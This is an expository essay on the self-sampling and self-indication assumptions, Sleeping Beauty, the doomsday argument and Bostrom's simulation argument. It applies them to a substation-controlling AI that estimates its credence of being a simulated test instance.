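# How self-sampling and self-indication answer an AI that asks whether it is simulated

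## The question and the two rules for answering it

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are two rules for forming beliefs when one does not know who, where or when one is. Philosophers and physicists developed them while thinking about the size of the universe and the future of humanity. The rules apply equally to an AI that cannot tell whether it is running in the ordinary world or in a simulation, and they can give it very different answers.

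Suppose an AI controls the switches in an electricity substation. It receives written instructions from an operator and readings from voltage and temperature sensors, and it sends back commands. It knows about the substation only through data. A laboratory that wants to see how the AI handles a fault could produce the same instructions and readings on a computer and feed them to a second running instance, whose commands would open and close simulated breakers. If the laboratory is careful, neither instance can tell from its data whether the substation is real. The simulator (whoever runs the simulation) could also be a later civilisation reconstructing its past, or a distant superintelligence that runs simulations to influence what the AI does.

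Now suppose the AI obtains the laboratory's complete log. According to the log, one instance controls the real substation, while nine others, with the same inputs and stored memories, control simulated ones. The AI then knows every fact about the world that an outside observer could write down, but it still does not know whether a real breaker will open when it sends the command, because it does not know which of the ten instances it is. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) describes a villain in the same position, Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. Elga thinks he should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil. This applies the indifference rule, which divides your credence equally among all the copies you might be within one world. Elga also sharply distinguishes this kind of doubt from ordinary scepticism.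 Someone who wonders whether all of life is a dream is considering a strange hypothesis about the world, whereas Dr. Evil already knows that the duplicate exists.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A world is one complete way things might be, including how many copies of the AI exist in it. A copy is any running AI with the same total evidence as the AI asking the question. The asker and the instance at the real substation both count as copies, and the word doesn't imply that there is an original somewhere else. A copy is simulated if a simulator's computer produces its surroundings, and unsimulated otherwise. A world contains S simulated copies and B unsimulated copies, for a total of N = S + B. In the world of the log, S is 9, B is 1 and N is 10.

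*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) counts observers at particular moments, so a person who has the same experience twice, with their memory wiped in between, counts twice. This matters here because an AI restarted from the same saved state, with the same input, also counts twice.

Usually there is no log. The AI considers several candidate worlds with different numbers of copies, and it assigns each world a prior, which is its credence in that world based on ordinary evidence such as the laboratory's habits and computing budget. On Carlsmith's account, the prior already reflects the fact that someone has this evidence and leaves out only the fact that this someone is the AI itself.

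Carlsmith uses an example to show why stopping at the prior is a mistake. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms however it lands. On heads, he gives one of them a red jacket and the other nine blue jackets. On tails, he gives all ten red jackets. You wake up in a red jacket. Someone would have woken up in red either way, so the prior stays at 1/2. But you were ten times as likely to get a red jacket on tails as on heads, so your credence in heads should drop to 1/11.

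### The update rules

Under SSA, the AI reasons as if it were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in its reference class. Bostrom (2002) introduced the rule under this name in *Anthropic Bias*. R stands for the size of the reference class in a given world. Nobody has settled which observers belong in the class. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) gives the range of options, from all possible sentient beings to people exactly identical to your current self.

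Under SIA, the AI weights each world's probability in proportion to N, the number of observers in that world who have the AI's evidence. The calculation doesn't use a reference class.

For a world with prior p, N copies and R members of the reference class, the two rules assign these weights:

- SSA: p × N/R
- SIA: p × N

Each world's credence is its weight divided by the total weight of all the worlds under consideration. Both rules then split that credence equally among the copies in that world.

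We can check both rules with the jacket example. On heads, N is 1 and R is 10. On tails, both are 10. SSA therefore gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 10/10 = 1/2. SIA gives heads 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and tails 1/2 × 10 = 5. The ratio of heads to tails is 1 to 10 under both rules, so both give heads a probability of 1/11. They agree because the reference class is the same size in both worlds, so SSA divides both weights by the same number, which doesn't change the probabilities after normalisation.

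The rules prescribe credences and do not describe a mechanism, so talk of random draws does not imply that anyone held a lottery. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare this to the Monty Hall game, where a contestant may give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 without believing that a random device placed the prize. Bostrom makes the same point by denying that he assumes any "time-travelling stochastic stork".

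Carlsmith offers a story for each rule to aid intuition. In the SIA story, God reaches into an enormous crowd of possible people who all have the same evidence as you, and pulls out as many as the world has places for. You were more likely to be pulled out if the world had many places. In the SSA story, God goes looking for you if a world has any place for someone with your evidence, however many such places there are, and then makes you a random member of the reference class. Carlsmith finds neither story very satisfying and instead identifies the rules with their arithmetic. This seems wise, since people who find both stories absurd still have to assign some credence.

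### Sleeping Beauty

The standard case in which the two rules give different answers is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days. They toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads, twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows all this. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

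Her wakings are analogous to copies. She has the same evidence at each one, and she wakes once on heads and twice on tails. If the reference class for SSA contains only these wakings, the calculations are as follows.

| World | Prior p | N | R | SSA weight | SIA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Credence in heads | | | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

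The SSA figure depends on the reference class containing nothing else. In Bostrom's version of the experiment, the figure becomes 2/5 if the class also includes Beauty's other waking moments, and it approaches 1/3 as the class includes more observers outside the experiment.

People also argue for 1/2 and for 1/3 without using either rule. The simple argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads started at 1/2 and she learned nothing on waking, because she always knew she would wake up. The simple argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, roughly a third of all wakings follow heads. The argument for 1/3 is weaker than it looks, because the coin also lands heads in half of the experiments, and the dispute is more or less about which of these frequencies Beauty's credence should match.

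Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not rely on frequencies. When Beauty wakes, it is either Monday and the coin lands heads (H1), Monday and the coin lands tails (T1), or Tuesday and the coin landed tails (T2).

1. Suppose she learned that the toss came out tails. She would then be in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and belong to the same world, so she should give them equal credence. Hence T1 and T2 are equally probable for her now.
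2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and the timing should not affect her answer. Suppose she learned that it was Monday. Her credence in heads would then concern a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and it should be 1/2. Hence H1 and T1 are equally probable for her now.
3. All three are equally probable, and together they make 1. So H1, the only one with heads in it, gets 1/3.

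The argument depends mainly on the second step. Someone who says 1/2 on waking, splits the other half equally between T1 and T2, and then updates in the usual way on learning that it is Monday ends up with a credence of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 in heads, which is hard to accept for a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. Elga acknowledges that his own answer is odd too. On Sunday, Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads and is certain that on Monday she will have 1/3, though she expects to learn nothing new about the world in between. He explains that her position in time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and because she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, her overall credence in heads is 1/3. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, thinks both camps are mistaken and proposes a hybrid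 model meant to keep what is attractive in each.

### Where the rules come from

Both rules come from the doomsday argument, which is about human extinction. According to Bostrom, the physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, the philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

In Bostrom's illustration of Leslie's version, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose the priors are 5% and 95%, and you know that you are roughly the 60-billionth human. One person in each world has your birth rank, so N is 1 in both. If the reference class is all humans, R is 200 billion in one world and 200 trillion in the other. SSA then raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. Most people who encounter this argument are sure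 that something is wrong with it, but they disagree about what.

SIA entered the literature as one way of resisting the doomsday argument. Dennis Dieks used something like SIA in 1992, and in 1994 Kopf and colleagues showed that it cancels the doomsday shift exactly. Bostrom, who named SIA, treats it as an addition to SSA. He first multiplies each world's prior, p, by its number of observers, R, and then applies SSA, which multiplies the result by N/R. The Rs cancel, leaving p × N, so Carlsmith can present SIA as a separate rival to SSA that uses no reference class. In the doomsday case N is 1 in both worlds, so the probability of the smaller total returns to 5%.

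Brewer and colleagues describe another method, which Radford Neal proposed in 2006. It conditions on the fact that someone, somewhere, has exactly these memories, without specifying who. It often gives the same p × N weights as applying SSA and SIA together.

Bostrom rejects SIA in the book. He also treats SSA as provisional and eventually replaces it with a principle about observers at particular moments. Carlsmith's version of SSA already includes this change, since it counts by moments.

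A year later, Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors; civilisations that can run such simulations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of them; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. People often remember the paper as claiming the third, but Bostrom suggests spreading one's credence roughly evenly over all three.

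Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach the required stage, and n the average number of ancestor simulations that such a civilisation runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the real history it imitates, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is fn/(fn + 1). That is close to 1 unless fn is small, and fn is small only if few civilisations reach that stage or those that do run few simulations. In Carlsmith's shorter version of the conclusion, either the ratio of simulated to unsimulated beings of the relevant kind is not high, or we are simulated.

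The last step, from "almost all such people are simulated" to "we almost certainly are", relies only on an indifference rule within a single world. The substation AI could reason the same way from the ratio of S to B if it knew both numbers. But an AI that does not know whether its laboratory is running nine simulations or none needs a rule such as SSA or SIA, because it has to compare worlds with different numbers of copies.

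## When the number of copies is known

SSA and SIA disagree only about how much credence to give each world. If the AI knows which world it is in, that world gets a credence of 1 under either rule, and the AI divides that credence equally among the copies. The substation example has nine simulated copies and one unsimulated copy, so both rules give the AI a credence of 9/10 that it is simulated.

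The choice of reference class makes no difference to this. Suppose the class contains 1,000 observers, ten of whom are the copies. A random draw has a 9/1,000 chance of picking a simulated copy and a 10/1,000 chance of picking any copy at all. The AI knows it is one of the copies, so it divides the first number by the second. For a class of any size R, the Rs cancel:

credence in being simulated = (S/R) / ((S + B)/R) = S/(S + B)

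The reference class only has to include all the copies. SIA multiplies this world's weight by ten, but this has no effect because there is no other world to compare it with.

Bostrom's simulation argument uses a rule of the same form, which he calls a "bland indifference principle". If you know that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences indicates whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to learning that 60% of people carry a stretch of junk DNA with no observable effects, in which case your credence that you carry it should be 0.6.

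Birch (2012) works through the consequences in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. Suppose you have credence 0.7 that one of Bostrom's first two possibilities, early extinction or a lack of interest in ancestor simulations, is true. You must then have credence of about 0.3 that nearly all people with experiences like yours are simulated, and the principle turns nearly all of that 0.3 into credence that you are simulated yourself. This calculation does not favour worlds for having more observers, so rejecting SIA does not avoid Bostrom's argument.

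### Why divide credence equally?

Elga defends the indifference rule with a series of thought experiments. In the important one, researchers duplicate a man in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads.

1. Suppose they wake both men whatever happens. Each man wonders whether he is the original, and p is his credence that he is. The toss has nothing to do with who he is, so "heads, and I am the original" gets 0.1 × p, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" gets 0.9 × (1 − p).
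2. Suppose instead that they wake only the original on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes seems to have learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. The man who wakes alone knows that one of the two combinations in step 1 is true. For his credence in heads to be 10%, the tails combination has to be nine times as probable as the heads combination. So 0.9 × (1 − p) = 9 × 0.1 × p, which makes p equal to 1/2.

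The weak point is step 2. If a man starts with p = 0.8 and wakes alone, his credence in heads becomes 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. He can say that waking did tell him something about the coin, because the original wakes only on heads and he thought he was probably the original. His reasoning is consistent. Step 2 is true only if p is already 1/2, so the argument will persuade only people who find the 10% more obvious than the rule.

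Any reason one copy has for thinking it is special is also available to all the others. If the substation AI is inclined to believe that its breakers are real, nine simulated copies have the same inclination and are wrong.

One of Weatherson's objections to indifference rules, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), is that they confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because he knows the odds. Someone with no idea of the odds faces uncertainty. Weatherson thinks this is our default state and that moving from it to risk is "a cognitive achievement". No chance process like the wheel decided which instance the AI would be, so on this view the AI isn't justified in assigning a probability of 90%.

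One reply is that the simulation argument requires only something weaker than equal division. The AI might reasonably refuse to say that the probability that it is simulated is exactly 90%, but it has no reason to be 99% confident that it is the unsimulated copy. This limits the reply, though, because an AI that declines to give any number at all isn't saying that it is probably simulated.

Weatherson also objects that indifference rules lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side under half a metre is 1/2 if you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, but 1/8 if you spread it evenly over the possible volumes. Bostrom answers that his rule only divides credence among observers, who come in whole numbers. This works if the number is finite, but with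 infinitely many copies, an equal share for each would be zero. Bostrom sets infinite worlds aside in his original paper. He later suggests looking at the fraction of simulated observers in larger and larger spheres of space, which Carlsmith thinks has significant problems. Instead of dividing credence equally, some people weight copies by how simple they are to specify, an approach that comes up again with simulations run to influence an AI.

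Weatherson also questions Elga's concept of evidence, on which people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. Philosophers known as externalists deny this. They think that someone looking at a real hand has better evidence than a brain in a vat having the same experience, and they could say that the instance at the real substation has better evidence than the other nine. Carlsmith quotes replies from Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. Bostrom argues that if nearly all observers like you are simulated, you have good reason to distrust your senses on the narrow question of what you are physically made of. Chalmers compares this to seeing a zebra at the zoo, which is normally good evidence of a zebra, but not if you know that most zoos contain holograms. These replies seem right for an AI that has read the log, since externalists also accept that one piece of evidence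 can undermine another.

McQueen and Müller (2026) argue in *Realism about the external world* that physics can't settle the matter, because a complete physical description doesn't imply any credence about which observer you are, and no experiment that others could check would test one. They disagree about what to do next. One defends a theory in which you are an abstract pattern of information. In this theory, asking which physical copy you are is like asking whether the number five is really the fingers on your left hand or on your right. The number of copies is irrelevant, and you should expect whatever follows most naturally from your experience so far. This avoids the indifference rule but requires denying that the physical world is fundamental, and the other author objects that it isn't clear what an observer is in this theory.

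### How alike do the observers have to be?

Copies, as defined earlier, have exactly the same total evidence. Bostrom's argument is meant to cover far more observers than just copies, since even a very detailed ancestor simulation presumably wouldn't reproduce anyone's experience exactly. Carlsmith notes that Bostrom concedes this. So does the reasoning still work for observers who are merely similar?

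Sometimes you should clearly divide your credence evenly among people who are not exact copies of you. In one of Carlsmith's cases, you wake up in a white room with a 3 on your hand. According to a sign, God made nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them all in rooms like yours, and marked each with a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat. Nobody else has a 3, so you have no exact copies. But each simulated person was as likely to get the 3 as the unsimulated one, so your number is not evidence about whether you are simulated, and your credence in being simulated should stay at 90%.

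He turns this into a general constraint. It applies to any group you know you belong to, such as people who wake up in white rooms with signs, if two conditions hold. First, if you knew only that you were in the group and that a fraction x of it was simulated, your credence in being simulated would be x. Second, the rest of your evidence is equally likely whether or not you are simulated. Your credence should then stay at x. The constraint applies to every group that meets these conditions, so you don't have to find the one correct group, as you do with SSA's reference class. It can be very strict. If a world has 999,999 simulated members for each unsimulated one, your credence that you are in that world and unsimulated can be at most one in a million. If your credence in that world is only 20%, the limit is one in five million.

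The question gets harder when you also have information about how the simulated people differ from you. In Carlsmith's bookshelf case, you are a mediocre office worker watching television next to your books when the government's scientific authorities, who have never misled you, make several announcements. They say that humans are the only life in a finite universe. Simulating all of human mental history takes about 10³⁶ operations, and future planet-sized computers will perform 10⁴² operations per second, so one of them could simulate a whole history in about a millionth of a second. The government has committed to running exactly a billion of these simulations. The simulations will lose many details, and none of the simulated people will have the same books on their shelves as you. The simulated governments will make similar announcements, but the real government will switch the simulations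 off before anyone in them can run simulations of their own.

If you believe all of this, you have to conclude that you are not simulated. The world described on television contains a billion simulated histories, but the only person who sees your books is in the unsimulated one, so you know exactly where you are. The usual way of presenting the simulation argument starts from the world as science describes it and claims that you can't tell where in that world you are. That claim is false if no simulated observer shares your exact observations.

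This feels like a trick, and Carlsmith doesn't think your books should reassure you. He compares the bookshelf with a case in which the authorities decide to simulate only squid-people with tentacle arms. In his experience, many people readily believe the whole announcement in this version. They can see their hands, so they know they aren't squid-people. But the hands are the same kind of evidence as the books, and he suspects that the reasoning is sound in both cases or in neither.

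Carlsmith supports this with a third case. A scientist enters a room with a button that will create a billion simulated people whose experiences are exactly like hers as she faces the button. She plans to press it. In her place, Carlsmith would be uncomfortable assuming that he was the unsimulated one. Suppose the scanner used for the simulations has a small flaw, so that the simulated people will see different patterns of random light specks from the ones she sees. If this difference is enough to reassure her, she should panic when she finds a note from a student who has repaired the scanner. It is hard to believe that the note should matter so much.

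### The argument from priors

Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument. Type 1 starts from the premise that certain claims about computing power are very likely to be true, and Bostrom's argument appears to be of this type. Type 2 relies only on the claim that you can't give much credence to being unsimulated in a world where nearly everyone in your position is simulated, so it needs no premise about computing power. Carlsmith prefers Type 2 and supports it by looking at priors over several worlds with the same structure.

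In a version of the bookshelf case with nine simulations instead of a billion, there are ten planets, one unsimulated and nine simulated, and people on all of them hear the same sort of announcements. Your exact books could be on any of the ten, which gives ten possible worlds. Before you look, a shelf of ordinary twenty-first-century books is no more likely to be on one planet than on another, so the ten worlds have equal priors. Your observations occur once in each world, so seeing the books doesn't favour any of them. The world that the authorities described, with your books on the unsimulated planet, is only one of the ten, so your credence in it can't exceed 10%. With a billion simulations, the limit is about one in a billion.

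SSA and SIA still agree here, even though the argument compares worlds. Each of the ten worlds contains one person with your evidence and the same total number of observers, so neither rule changes the worlds' relative probabilities.

The squid case requires more abstraction. One species simulates a second, whose members wrongly expect to simulate a third. Humans might be simulating squid, or lions might be simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid. Carlsmith sees no reason why humans should be more likely, on priors, to be the simulators than the simulated. If he is right, having human hands is poor evidence that you are unsimulated, though he admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive. The priors don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose there are a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one, and an unsimulated life is a million times more likely than a simulated one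 to be as boring as yours. The odds are still a thousand to one that you are simulated.

It is hard to decide which worlds have the same structure, because the answer depends on how you describe them. This is the problem of the cubes again. In another of Carlsmith's cases, the government plans to put a tag in the visual field of every simulated person that reads "you are a sim". You see no tag. This may not show that you aren't simulated, because simulated people might be hearing false announcements about tags too, and Carlsmith finds it quite unclear what to conclude. The argument is most convincing with the specks of light, where the worlds are almost identical, and it gets weaker as the differences grow.

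### When the inputs are digital

Exact duplication is far-fetched for people but easy for software. Everything the substation AI knows about its surroundings reaches it as a string of digits, and its memories are data in a file. A laboratory that has recorded the string and saved the file can give exact copies of both to another instance. If the AI is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, the new instance will also send the same commands, so the recorded readings will still fit throughout a replay of the episode. The AI then has copies in the strict sense, so it needs only the indifference rule and can ignore the harder question of which worlds are similar to each other.

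But a replay needs a recording, and a laboratory that tests the AI before installing it has none, so it has to invent the voltages. A laboratory that has a recording also has to invent voltages if the AI chooses its outputs partly at random and the replayed instance sends a command that the original never sent.

When the simulator can only approximate the real inputs, the AI's credence that it is simulated depends on how likely its evidence is in each setting. Suppose that the last digits of the voltages vary at random, and the simulator reproduces that variation perfectly. A reading of 230.17 volts is then like the 3 on your hand, and the AI's credence stays at 90%, even though no other instance may have seen that exact number. Now suppose that the real voltage always has a slight flicker, which only one in five simulated instances would see. An AI that sees the flicker should multiply its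 odds of 9 to 1 by 1/5, which gives 9 to 5, or a credence of about 64%. If only one in a thousand simulated instances would see the flicker, the credence falls below 1%.

So an AI can easily rule out a bad enough simulation, but only if it knows what a real substation looks like. If it learned about the flicker in training, and the training data also came from a simulator, the calculation is much less useful.

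The bookshelf problem also has a version for AIs. Suppose the log shows a reading of 230.17 volts at noon only for the real substation, and the AI remembers seeing that reading then. If the log is accurate, the AI is at the real substation. But a simulator could give every simulated instance a false log that attributes that instance's own reading to the real substation alone. By the argument from priors, the log should reassure the AI only if the AI has some reason to think that simulators rarely do this.

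### Selective scepticism

Birch's main objection is that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and ignores the rest for no good reason. He identifies three claims that can't all be true:

- Scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- Our evidence doesn't support any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have two real human hands.
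- We know at least as much about what we ourselves are made of as we do about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the claim about computation to show that future civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulations. He needs the claim about hands because an indifference principle is appropriate only when you have no relevant evidence. He therefore has to hold the odd view that we know more about the computers of the far future than about our own hands.

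Birch considers several defences of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom could drop the claim about computation and argue that either we are simulated already, or our evidence is sound and his original argument applies. Birch answers with a modified DNA example, in which someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on getting the true figure. It is then no longer obvious that your credence in being a carrier should be at least 60%. Another defence is that even simulated computers are evidence of what computers can do, because the machine simulating them must be at least as powerful as they are. But a simulator could give one observer the experience of seeing a powerful computer without simulating the computer itself.

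Birch allows one exception, for exact duplicates of the kind Elga discusses. If you and your duplicate live in the same world and have the same beliefs and evidence, you can doubt which of the two you are without doubting anything else. This is no longer true if there are even small differences between you. For example, if you know that bananas are a different colour for your duplicate, you can't be sure what colour bananas really are. Birch thinks simulated people would be in this position about computation, because he sees no reason to expect simulators to be truthful about the laws of physics.

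The best reply is the Type 2 argument, which assumes nothing about the limits of computation. It also gives a reason for doubting some beliefs but not others. In the example with ten planets, each of the ten worlds contains nine simulations, and the worlds differ only in where your books are. Your doubt about the books therefore comes from the priors and doesn't require you to doubt the number of simulations.

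However, suppose you were sure that you were unsimulated but had a credence of 20% that most people like you are simulated. The reply means that you have to change one of these. You could raise your credence that you are simulated to nearly 20%, or you could decide that most people like you are almost certainly not simulated. Carlsmith thinks the second option looks dogmatic, rather like the scientist concluding that her button must be broken because otherwise she would probably be simulated. But he doesn't claim to know where our credences should end up.

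Much depends on how the substation AI learned of the nine simulations. If it has good reason to think that all ten instances received the same accurate log, it falls under the exception Birch allows, and it can doubt which instance it is while still trusting the log. If it has only inferred from its inputs that someone had the resources to run nine simulations, Birch's objection applies, because a simulated AI's inputs are whatever the simulator chose to provide. In that case the AI doesn't know S and B, so it can't simply divide one by the other.

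## When the number of copies is uncertain

Suppose the laboratory flips a fair coin to choose the number of simulated copies. It always runs one unsimulated AI at the substation. On heads it also runs 99 simulated copies, and on tails it runs none. The AI knows about the coin but not how it landed. B is therefore 1 in both worlds, while S is 99 on heads and 0 on tails.

SSA needs a reference class to give an answer. Narrow SSA includes only the exact copies, so the size of the class, R, equals the number of copies, N, in every world. Including other observers would change the figures.

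1. Each world's weight is p × N/R. Since R and N are equal, the weight is just p, so heads and tails get 1/2 each.
2. On heads there are 100 copies, and each gets 1/2 ÷ 100 = 0.005. The 99 simulated copies get 0.495 between them.
3. On tails the only copy is unsimulated, and it gets the whole 1/2.

So the AI's credence that it is simulated is 0.495. SIA starts from different weights.

1. Each world's weight is p × N, which is 1/2 × 100 = 50 for heads and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for tails.
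2. The total is 50.5, so the credence in heads is 50/50.5 = 100/101, or about 0.99.
3. Each of the 100 copies on heads gets 1/101. The 99 simulated ones get 99/101, or about 0.98.

| Possibility | Narrow SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and simulated (99 copies together) | 0.495 | 99/101 |
| Heads, and unsimulated | 0.005 | 1/101 |
| Tails, and unsimulated | 0.5 | 1/101 |

The AI could be in any of 101 positions across the two worlds, and SIA assigns each of them equal credence. Narrow SSA assigns the single position on tails as much credence as the 100 positions on heads combined.

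If a thousand laboratories did this, about 500 would get heads, so there would be 1,000 unsimulated AIs and about 49,500 simulated ones. Of all these AIs, 98% would be simulated, which is SIA's figure. Averaging the simulated fraction across laboratories gives narrow SSA's 49.5%, because the fraction is 99% in half of them and zero in the rest. Both figures correctly describe the thousand laboratories. As with Beauty's wakings, the counting doesn't determine which figure the AI's credence should match.

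### Two ways of averaging

Both answers are special cases of general formulas. In these formulas, E[X] is the prior expectation of X, or the average of X over the candidate worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities.

Under narrow SSA each world keeps its prior, and a share S/(S + B) of that prior goes to being simulated. Adding up the worlds gives:

credence in being simulated (narrow SSA) = E[S/(S + B)]

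The fraction is zero in any world without simulations and at most 1 in any other world. The credence therefore can't exceed the prior probability that someone runs simulations. In the coin example this cap is 0.5, and 99 copies bring the credence within half a percentage point of it, so even a billion copies would hardly raise it further.

Under SIA every copy in a world gets a weight of p, so the simulated copies in that world have a total weight of p × S and the unsimulated ones p × B. Adding up the worlds gives the odds, which are the credence in being simulated divided by the credence in being unsimulated:

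odds of being simulated (SIA) = E[S] : E[B]

For the coin, E[S] is 49.5 and E[B] is 1, which gives odds of 49.5 to 1, or a credence of 99/101. These odds have no upper limit, because a large enough S can offset any prior above zero, however small.

The difference is large when simulations are unlikely but would be numerous. Suppose the AI has a credence of 1/1000 that the laboratory runs a million simulated copies and 999/1000 that it runs none. Narrow SSA gives a credence of 1/1000 × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, that the AI is simulated. Under SIA, E[S] is 1,000 and E[B] is still 1, so the credence is 1000/1001, or about 0.999. An AI using narrow SSA can mostly ignore simulations here, while one using SIA should be almost certain that its breakers aren't real.

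The AI that uses narrow SSA mostly needs to know whether the laboratory runs simulations, while the one that uses SIA also needs to know how many copies it runs. For the latter, a mistake about the number matters as much as a mistake about the probability. If the AI learns that the plan is for a billion copies but is a thousand times less likely to go ahead than it thought, SIA still gives a 0.999 probability that it is simulated, but under narrow SSA the probability drops to about one in a million.

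If N is the same in every world, the formulas agree however many copies are simulated, because dividing by N before or after averaging makes no difference. They also nearly agree if the simulations add little to the total. Suppose 1,000 real substations each have an unsimulated copy, and heads adds 99 simulated ones. Narrow SSA then gives 1/2 × 99/1,099, or about 0.045, and SIA gives 49.5/1,049.5, or about 0.047. The formulas disagree in the original example because heads multiplies the number of copies by a hundred.

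### Learning that you are unsimulated

Suppose the laboratory convinces the AI that it is the unsimulated one, perhaps with a message that simulated copies never receive. The AI can cross out the first row of the table and rescale the others. Under SIA, the two remaining rows each have probability 1/101, so its credence in heads goes back to 1/2. Under narrow SSA, they have 0.005 and 0.5, so its credence in heads drops to 0.005/0.505 = 1/101, or about 0.01.

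SIA now weights each world by p × B, and narrow SSA weights it by p × B/N. If B is the same in every world, the AI's credences under SIA return to its prior. In the example with a million copies, its credence that the laboratory runs them goes back to 1 in 1,000 under SIA and falls to about 1 in a billion under narrow SSA.

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) describes a thought experiment with the same numbers as the coin example. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. Under SSA, your credence that you are in cell 1 is 50.5% before you leave your cell. When you step outside and see that you were in cell 1, your credence in heads falls to 1/101.

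This result is harder to accept if the coin has not yet been tossed. The laboratory could run the unsimulated AI in the morning, toss the coin in the evening, and feed the morning's inputs to the simulated copies overnight. The arithmetic stays the same, so an AI that learns at noon that it is unsimulated must be 99% sure that a fair coin will land tails that evening. Sleeping Beauty's credence of 2/3 in heads on Monday was a milder version of this problem. With enough copies, the AI's credence in tails can be arbitrarily close to 1.

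Carlsmith thinks this is worse than anything SIA implies about cosmology, because the AI is disagreeing with a known chance about something that hasn't happened yet. The problem gets stranger if the AI's own decisions determine how many observers there will be. In Bostrom's example, Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of that would normally be about one in ten thousand.

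Suppose there would be two billion people in total if Adam and Eve had the child. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live. If it doesn't, they are two people in two billion, so SSA divides the weight of that outcome by a billion. This changes the odds on the deer from 9,999 to 1 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour.

Defenders of SSA answer first with an analogy. An urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls numbered 1 to 100, depending on a fair coin toss. You draw a ball at random and it is number 1. Everyone agrees that the urn probably contains one ball, and by the same calculation the probability that it contains a hundred is 1/101. Bostrom points out that the ball is still a random draw after you have read its number. If the AI was right to reason as if it were a random copy before the message, it should continue to do so afterwards. Critics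 accept this reasoning about the urn but deny that the AI resembles a ball drawn from it. You were always going to draw exactly one ball, whereas under SIA a world with a hundred copies gave the AI a hundred chances to exist with its evidence.

Bostrom answers that the example only shows what Adam has reason to believe. It doesn't follow that carrying out the experiment would produce strange coincidences or that Adam would have magical powers. A bystander who knows that he isn't Adam can expect the deer to stay away and billions of people to be born after Adam. This answers the worry about magical powers, but Adam is still rationally confident that the deer will come, which is what most people found absurd in the first place.

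David Lewis, who defended 1/2 as Beauty's credence in heads on waking, accepted that it rises to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. He argued that learning the day tells Beauty something about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet, and that her credence doesn't have to match the coin's known chance if she has other evidence about the result. The unsimulated AI could say the same about learning that it isn't one of tonight's copies. But the two sides disagree about whether that fact is evidence about the coin, so the reply makes the position consistent without giving anyone else a reason to accept it.

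SIA can also lead you into a mistake that you foresee but can't avoid. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a puppy, and a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if, and only if, the boulder swerves. Under SIA, you should expect the puppy to die before you go into your room. Once you are inside, you should think the boulder almost certainly swerved, since a world where it did has vastly more people in your position. Carlsmith's defence is that SIA at least never gives you a reason to use the machine to save puppies, whereas SSA does give you a reason to try the equivalent trick of threatening to create a trillion other people if the boulder doesn't swerve.

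### Can the self-sampler keep 1/2 both times?

The figure of 1/101 follows from three assumptions:

- Before the message, the AI's credence in heads is 1/2.
- Given heads, it is equally likely to be any of the 100 copies.
- When the message arrives, it updates in the usual way, by crossing out what it has ruled out and rescaling the rest.

Anyone who wants the AI to end up with a credence of 1/2 in heads has to reject one of these two assumptions. The first fails under SIA, because the AI starts with a credence of 100/101 in heads. Rejecting the second gives 1/2 only if the AI is certain that it would be the unsimulated copy on heads. If it has any doubt about that, the message is still evidence for tails.

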